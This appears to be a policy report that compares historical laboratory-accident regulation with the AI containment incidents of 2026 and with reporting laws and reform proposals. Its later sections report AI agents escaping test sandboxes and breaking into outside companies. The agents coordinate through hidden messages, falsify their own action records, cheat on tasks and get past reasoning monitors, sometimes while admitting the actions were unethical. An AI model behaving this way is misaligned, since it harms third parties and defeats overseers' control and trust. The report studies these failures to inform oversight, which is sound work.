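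Having an existing agency did not guarantee a fast regulatory response either. Britain's took about nine months after the Pirbright escape, while the United States' took 31 months after CDC disclosed its anthrax accident, although both countries already had regulations and inspectors.

### Concealment

In the table, the discovery of a cover-up never led to stricter rules for everyone. UCSF and Texas A&M had both kept quiet about serious problems, and each case was followed only by a guideline. Concealment seems to have had more effect on the organisation responsible than on the rules. Texas A&M, for instance, paid far more than the Wisconsin university that had reported its own breach.

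The Gelsinger case, which is not in the table, suggests that concealment can have a wider effect, and two cases are far too few to rule this out. When NIH asked about similar trials, researchers disclosed hundreds of serious events they had not reported to it, and both NIH and the FDA tightened their requirements. These reports showed that many gene therapy researchers were ignoring the same duty, whereas the hidden infections at Texas A&M looked like one university's misconduct.

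### Support from the people being regulated

This column has too many unknowns to test properly. Vaccine manufacturers supported regulation in 1902 and biologists proposed it in 1974, and both times it came quickly. But chemical companies resisted new disclosure duties after Bhopal and Congress imposed them anyway, so their support was not necessary.

An industry may give way on regulation without being persuaded, as the 1938 drug law shows. Many companies opposed the strongest versions of the bill, but they tried to weaken it rather than defeat it. Cavers thought they held back mainly because their sales depended on consumers' goodwill, which a public victory over safety rules might damage. He also thought a milder bill would have won support from important parts of the industry. So industry support may be a better guide to how strict a rule is than to whether one will pass.

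### Gaps and repeated accidents

Some incidents exposed a gap in the binding rules, while others involved breaches of existing rules. This distinction is not among the seven columns, but it fits the cases better than most of them do. Smallpox laboratories in Britain had no legal duty to notify anyone, and American laboratories had no binding standard for proving that anthrax was dead. In both cases officials wrote a new rule. At UCLA and Texas A&M, the law already covered most of what had gone wrong, so officials mainly punished the offender. The one real gap at Texas A&M was an unclear definition of exposure, which officials later filled.

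Several cases outside the table fit this pattern. China had no comparable national regulations when SARS escaped in Beijing, and it issued some within months. It already had detailed rules when a factory in Lanzhou released brucellosis bacteria, and it revoked the factory's licence. The American company that tested altered bacteria on its roof paid a fine for breaking pesticide law. But a gap leads to a rule only if somebody has the power and the will to close it. The explosion at Texas Tech showed that federal safety law did not cover state universities in Texas, and Congress did not extend it to them.

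Repeated accidents also appear to make disclosures more consequential, as Kingdon and Balleisen both suggest. The Camden deaths followed those in St Louis, Birmingham followed London, Institute followed Bhopal, and CDC disclosed two accidents in the same summer that forgotten smallpox turned up at NIH. A second accident is harder to blame on bad luck or one careless person. It also tests the measures adopted after the first, which is why the failure of Britain's voluntary scheme was so damaging.

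Both explanations are somewhat suspect because they come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. With enough accidents, almost any new one will resemble an earlier one, and it is easier to call something a "gap" once officials have written a rule to fill it. A fairer test would classify new incidents before anyone knew the outcome.

### Famous cases are not typical

Half of the incidents in the table led to binding rules. The share among all laboratory incidents is surely tiny, since most never become public. Historians remember the cases that changed something, so comparing famous cases exaggerates the chance that a disclosure will matter. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in *Policy Shock*. The book aimed to explain how rules change, so it mostly studied crises that had led to some change.

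Choosing famous cases can also hide a real difference. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents harm outsiders, and four of those 10 lead to binding rules, as do two of the other 990. The rates are 40% and about 0.2%, a ratio of about 200. Now suppose a historian studies all six incidents that led to rules and six well-known ones that did not, two of which harmed outsiders. In this sample, four of the six incidents that harmed outsiders led to rules, as did two of the six others, the same split as in the table. The historian may conclude that harm to outsiders only doubles the chance of new rules.

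The split could also be due to chance. If chance alone decided which six of the twelve cases led to binding rules, at least four of those six would have outside victims about 28% of the time. That calculation treats the cases as independent, which they are not. The London outbreak shaped the response to Birmingham, and the UCSF case was a breach of the recombinant DNA guidelines.

Attribution may also seem more important than it is because of how outbreaks are recorded. A laboratory outbreak that nobody traces to its source is usually recorded as natural, so it isn't counted as a laboratory incident that failed to change the rules.

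Even among twelve cases, one well-documented exception is enough to show that harm to outsiders does not always lead to a rule, or that a rule can follow without such harm. But seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, and the table covers at most 12 of them, so it cannot show how much each feature contributes or what a new combination would lead to.

### Do governments overreact, or fix only the last accident?

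Maor (2012) argues in *Policy overreaction* that research on policy success and failure has neglected policies that do "too much" or come "too soon". American drug law is the standard example. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe and Australia. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. *New Rules for New Drugs* notes that thalidomide's effectiveness had never been the issue. The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, points out that the FDA had not approved the drug even under the older rules, which required less testing.

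The harm done by such a rule is hard to see. People injured by a bad drug can testify to Congress, but people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know a rule delayed it. Melnick cites Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer's related point that removing one danger can increase another. For instance, if a regulator withdraws a drug because of its side effects, doctors may have no good substitute.

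But a mismatch between the accident and the law does not prove that Congress panicked. According to Melnick, Carpenter showed that the FDA was already judging whether drugs worked before 1962, because it thought safety depended on what a drug was for. The law mostly confirmed a practice that officials had adopted deliberately. The Independent Institute, another critic of the agency, sees a pattern of officials using the crises of 1901, 1937 and 1960 to gain authority. Kingdon would broadly predict this pattern, and whether it is bad depends on whether the older proposal was a good one.

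Officials have responded to some laboratory accidents with misdirected restrictions and to others with too little regulation. The 2014 funding pause stopped experiments that had not caused any of that summer's accidents. After a Maryland institute mistakenly sent out live spores in 2004, officials fined it but set no general standard, and the army went on making the same mistake for years. Even a narrow rule aimed at that mistake would have been better than no general standard.

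One remedy for overreaction is to make rules easy to revise. NIH started with strict containment for recombinant DNA and relaxed it as the evidence improved, so an excessive rule did only limited harm. The chemical accident rules show the risk of this approach, which is that a new government can easily loosen a rule even when the evidence hasn't changed.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

Three of the six binding rules in the table were probably coming anyway. Godber had already said that Britain's voluntary scheme should become compulsory, New Jersey had passed a right-to-know law before Bhopal, and a national committee in Singapore was to study biosafety. The case is weaker for the other three, because there seems to have been no bill before the deaths of 1901, no settled plan to change Pirbright's regulator before the escape, and no binding American standard for inactivated pathogens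 until the anthrax shipments.

Birkland now describes disasters as events that can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. He uses Three Mile Island to warn against overstating an accident's influence. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the American nuclear power industry's prospects had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident that many people think ended its growth.

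A disaster can change what a law contains even when the law would have passed anyway. Congress would probably have passed a new drug law in the late 1930s without the elixir deaths, but that law might still have let companies sell new medicines without first showing that they were safe.

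## How were AI containment incidents disclosed in 2026, and what followed?

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company. California's existing law on reporting serious AI incidents probably did not cover this one. The public found out because the victim noticed the intrusion and published an account. Over the next ten weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins of their own, and Australia's prime minister announced another. Governments responded with investigations, bills and voluntary guidance, but by early December no new binding rule had clearly resulted from the incidents.

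### The intrusion at Hugging Face

AI developers test how well their models can hack so they know what safeguards to add before release. They run these tests in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment, and usually switch off the filters that would stop a model from carrying out attacks. The models tested are "agents", which can act on a computer as well as answer questions.

The problems at OpenAI began two months before anyone outside the company heard of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but the people who later led the security response did not understand how serious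 the problems were.

OpenAI missed a clearer warning a month later. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and to the agents' messages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The activity grew until the software service crashed on 4 July. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, then took it offline and repaired it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

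Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools, and reported it to law enforcement. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. By then it had found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

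OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its staff to files the agents had stored elsewhere, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July. A week later it added that agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

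OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident two days after the alert that led it to the attack. It had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face was already investigating with outside specialists and would probably have found the connection. But OpenAI did not disclose the warnings from May and June until August.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had described a day earlier how it paused another unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

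### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. It started on 23 July, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a search of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

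An outside company called Irregular ran the tests, each of which asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access and everything was a simulation. But a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the internet connected, so Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude took that company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude published malicious software on a public site, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to gain further access. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then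 stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic also told Irregular on 27 July, and that is probably how the other developers found out. Irregular says that a single fault affected its tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and that it informed all four in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). OpenAI's case involving Irregular must have been separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, because that intrusion began in a sandbox that OpenAI ran itself.

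Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had done so. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said the model had made changes inside the victim's systems. Irregular said the fault was the one Anthropic had already disclosed, and that nothing had escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

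Google waited the longest to disclose its incident. Its Gemini models broke into three companies in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think it needed to tell the public. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. According to the *Journal*'s account, quoted by Willison (2026), Google said the model stopped each time once it had determined that the company was real. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

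Google's silence hid how common the problem was, although other developers could already learn of the danger because Anthropic and Meta had described the fault. In July, two months after Google's break-ins, KQED had pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and that the other developers might simply have kept quiet.

Another case came from a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain these actions.

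### Government websites

On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public website of Medicare statistics. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, dates the intrusion to 18 June, more than three months earlier. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Albanese, who had spoken by phone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the announcement, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident.

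The next day, OpenAI said its agents had also used several American government websites in unexpected ways, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. It said it had found no evidence that the agents had broken into any of the sites. But on the same day Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

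The table gives the main dates, all in 2026. "Found" is when the developer or tester learned what its model had done.

| Case | Event | Found | Victims told | Made public | Who disclosed it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, though the victim already knew of the attack | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Credentials, some internal data and private code taken |
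| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations breached, and malicious software run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic | Outside systems breached |
| Claude in UK tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August | AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions on the internet |
| Meta | Unclear | By late July | Unclear | 5 August | Meta and the press | One company breached and reportedly altered |
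| Google | May | End of July | Unclear | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper inquiry | Three companies breached, with reportedly nothing taken |
| Medicare statistics site | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | No personal information accessed |

Nobody is known to have been injured in these cases. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected the intrusion before a developer or tester did.

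### What the investigations found

In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI traced much of the agents' behaviour to impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in ExploitGym, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating, which may have made it more likely.

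The company had not applied its usual monitoring to the test. It estimates that its current system, which monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff also received the June alert and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on 19 July a second internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. So the repairs in early July had not been enough, and the danger extended beyond one model.

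OpenAI let two outside organisations examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but while a few declined, most of those active at its height joined anyway.

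The outside review also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. In July, OpenAI said the models had been trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Many had already worked out the answers by a shortcut but expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

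At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers checked contained small falsifications. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people, but investigators also rely on these records.

The review was only partly independent. METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave the reviewers more than a thousand complete records. But they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The reviewers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They did not examine the missed warnings or OpenAI's own investigation. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI set the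 dates they could study. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it provides little evidence about why OpenAI failed to stop them in May or June.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude had been told that everything was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September. It now thought that its models had dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

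The evidence came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the record and changed what it could see. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that they were real. In July, Anthropic had also been encouraged that its newest model stopped by itself. But when researchers reran that model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

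The September assessment disclosed further harm by one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had mentioned only access to data. The assessment also disclosed the fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed the relevant records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

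The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the real weakness was the chain of companies that build and run tests, because one partner had built all four tests. This explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once there, or what happened at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, where nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

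Anthropic signed an agreement in September for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have access to records and staff for at least eight weeks, and employees could share confidential information with it.

### What the reporting laws required

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

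1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
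4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first three categories clearly do not fit the Hugging Face case, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reports that the law also expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI would probably read the law the same way, but the fourth category is open to argument. Some of the agents got around OpenAI's controls and falsified records, and ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack, not whether it will deceive its developer. A regulator could therefore argue that this was deception outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that nobody had shown a materially higher risk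 of catastrophe.

A duty to report would have added little in that case, since OpenAI went public well within 15 days. It might have mattered more for Google, which waited about seven weeks, but Google's incidents did even less harm and fit the definition no better. A report would not have informed the public either, because the law keeps individual reports confidential and the state is due to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but that the work is not finished.

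SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models the developer uses only internally, so the state could examine OpenAI's containment even if the incident was not reportable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *The Paypers*, a trade publication, reported in November that the act gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined such incidents more broadly, and could have covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. Later amendments largely replaced that wording with California's, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face might well go unreported in New York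 too.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It covers similar incidents, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to have independent audits every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor might notice a missed warning like the one in June, which developers would not have to disclose if they had to report only the worst outcomes.

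The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply and suggests deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

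The Act has a different gap from the state laws. It applies to models that a company puts on the European market, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that the reporting rules may therefore not cover that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved, which gives European officials a better claim to jurisdiction, but they would still have to show that the harm was serious enough.

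Hacking laws applied throughout, though they were written for people who intend to break in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state would probably face an indictment or sanctions for doing the same thing.

### How governments responded

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered them to.

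The bill named the Hugging Face attack as an example, but the attack did not prompt it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The bill would probably not have required a report of the attack either, because the attack arose during structured testing. Developers would have to report events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring or a loss of control, but only if these happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

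Other members of Congress asked for rules that addressed the failure more directly. After Meta's disclosure, a letter dated 7 August from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. It said that excuses about misconfigured sandboxes were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

The White House preferred voluntary measures. In early August it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to discuss a new framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Officials had already been working on the framework, and Reuters reports that it would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*.

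That month the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance that defines AI control incidents and near misses. A shared definition of a near miss could help companies record events like those of May and June, which the state laws do not cover. But nobody can be fined for disregarding the guidance.

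Officials with existing legal powers went further. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more information, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. The companies must answer, but the commission has to show that they treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and it is not obvious that a breach of another company's servers counts as either. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also opened an inquiry.

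The developers themselves made the quickest changes. OpenAI shut down the research model responsible and delayed training runs. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, it now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside hacking tests on unreleased models and asked its testing partners to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. These measures address the failures more directly than any of the laws, but companies can drop them at any time.

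| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, from then |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, from then |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes |
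| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced but not passed | No |
| White House testing framework | Presented to developers in August | No |
| Federal guidance on control incidents | Issued in October | No |
| FTC and Alabama subpoenas | Issued | Yes, for the companies that received them |
| Developers' own controls | In use | No |

None of the binding laws in the table came from the disclosures. California, New York and the EU had adopted theirs before 2026, and Illinois's bill was already well advanced by July. The Kill Switch bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda. Any federal law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Bloomberg reported on 19 November that Trump had told foreign leaders, "we oppose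 any form of robust regulation".

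## How far do the lessons apply to AI?

The AI containment incidents of 2026 resemble the biology and chemistry incidents that led to binding rules. They affected outsiders, investigators traced them to particular developers, and existing laws had a gap. But they injured nobody, and few governments have inspectors who could judge how developers test their models. People also disagree about whether the test environments or the models themselves failed, which would call for different rules.

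### The 2026 incidents on the historical scale

The table scores the main AI incidents on the seven features used for the twelve historical cases.

| Case | Outsiders harmed | Source attributed | Disclosed by someone other than the operator | Independent public inquiry | Agency or draft rule already in place | Concealment exposed | Support from the regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
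| Anthropic's four cases | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Medicare statistics site | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

"Harmed" here includes stolen data and systems that agents broke into. If only injuries counted, every entry in that column would be "no", and the forecast would change. Among the historical incidents that harmed no outsiders, binding rules followed only two, Singapore's SARS infection and the American anthrax shipments. Both involved a disease already known to be deadly, whereas no escape from an AI test has yet killed anyone.

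The other features make a rule more likely. Every binding rule in the historical table came after an incident had been at least partly attributed, and OpenAI identified its models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. There is also a clear gap in the law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. The incidents also kept recurring, which made each one harder to dismiss as bad luck.

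History therefore suggests that a binding rule will come by about 2029, most likely through a change to an existing state or European law. This forecast is loose because it rests on twelve famous cases, none of which involved software.

The UCSF breach of 1977 is the main reason for doubt. It also hurt nobody, and the bills then before Congress failed, largely because new evidence showed that the hazard was small. The evidence on AI suggests that its hazard is not small. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

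Some of the people a rule would affect also want government to act. By early August more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace AI development, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. The letter resembles the one Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974, except that the biologists deferred some of their own experiments at once, while the AI employees asked only for the means to slow down later.

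### What AI shares with older hazards

As at UCSF and Texas A&M, the organisation responsible holds most of the evidence about an AI incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders still needed to know in July: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether it had seen similar incidents before. An OpenAI employee answered the last question, telling *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while" (quoted in Saunders, *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*).

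Harm can also reach people who have no connection with the laboratory. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them.

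Commercial rivalry gives organizations a reason not to disclose incidents, as it did when UCSF was racing to clone the insulin gene. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information face more scrutiny than those that don't. But rivalry can also encourage disclosures that make a company's products look impressive. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI's announcement also served as an advertisement, because it emphasized how capable the models were to break out rather than how badly the company had contained them. Laboratories don't attract customers by announcing how infectious an escaped virus was.

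### What is different about software

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, so a single fault can cause many incidents at once. Copying also helps investigators, who can rerun a model from any point in the record. Shooter had no way to do this for the events of the last week of July 1978 in Birmingham. For example, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not hold in the real world.

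Logs let developers find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In its wider search, Anthropic selected 9.2 million of 481 million records for Claude to review. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Microbiologists have nothing comparable, as the forgotten smallpox vials showed. But a search finds only what the developer kept and thought to look for, and the records can be misleading. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case in Anthropic's tests because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

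The legal definitions also differ. No pathogen law defines an incident by the pathogen's intent, but the American state laws count some AI incidents only if the model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena object that deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's intentions, and that a developer may not be able to tell whether it happened without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

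The federal guidance issued in October largely avoids this problem. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. It excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker who directed the agent. The visa applications would probably count as a control incident, though nobody was deceived or hurt.

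Enforcement is the biggest weakness. After the Pirbright escape, Britain could give responsibility for regulating animal pathogens to an agency that already inspected laboratories. The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly on regulation and compliance, according to *Five Things*. A small team might be enough, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than pathogen laboratories. But its members would have to judge sandbox designs and long records of agents' behaviour, and many of the people with those skills are employed by the developers.

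### Did the test environment fail, or the model?

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the failures happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted the people overseeing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. He suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system.

Klonick reached a similar view in July, writing that "Congress should regulate the door." She wants independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to third parties. She thinks a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine that is too powerful, but not careless testing. She also warns that a badly chosen rule is hard to replace, citing website cookie notices as an example.

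Others think the models' own conduct is the main concern. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after acknowledging that it was outside their task or unethical. Anthropic says that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but that Claude should still behave well when other barriers fail.

Training seems to be part of the cause of AI containment incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave as much. An inspector who checked only the sandbox would miss the effect of training.

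This second view leads to rules about the model itself: checks on how developers train it, tests of its behavior before they use it, even internally, and a power to slow or stop it. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, went further and renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

Thallam's explanation fits the tests that Irregular ran for several developers, where somebody had left a connection open. It does not fit the UK AI Security Institute's case, because the institute gave the model internet access on purpose. It partly fits the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI let the test continue after an alert, but the agents also used a previously unknown flaw that no checklist could have named. Klonick wrote before either company had published a full investigation, and the later reports contained evidence for both views.

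The 1976 NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA research required both a secure room and a weakened bacterium, and more of one could sometimes make up for less of the other. AI developers could likewise combine a sandbox, which is like the room, with training a model to behave well, which is like weakening the bacterium. Scientists could show in laboratory tests that foreign DNA in a weakened bacterium would almost never survive outside the laboratory. But Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and it calls the design of representative tests an open research problem.

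Until better tests exist, regulators have good reason to start with rules for the test environment, because an inspector can check whether a sandbox is sealed. These rules will protect people less as models get better at finding flaws in sandboxes.

### The reform proposals

Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations in a GovAI brief written in September. The historical cases support most of them, though some of the evidence comes from a single case.

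| Recommendation | Historical evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An airline crew reported narrowly missing the mountain that TWA flight 514 hit six weeks later | Good, mostly from aviation |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Most of the pathogen accidents happened during research, not in products on sale | Good |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Inquiries shaped the rules after Singapore and Pirbright, but Britain watered down the advice it received after London | Moderate |
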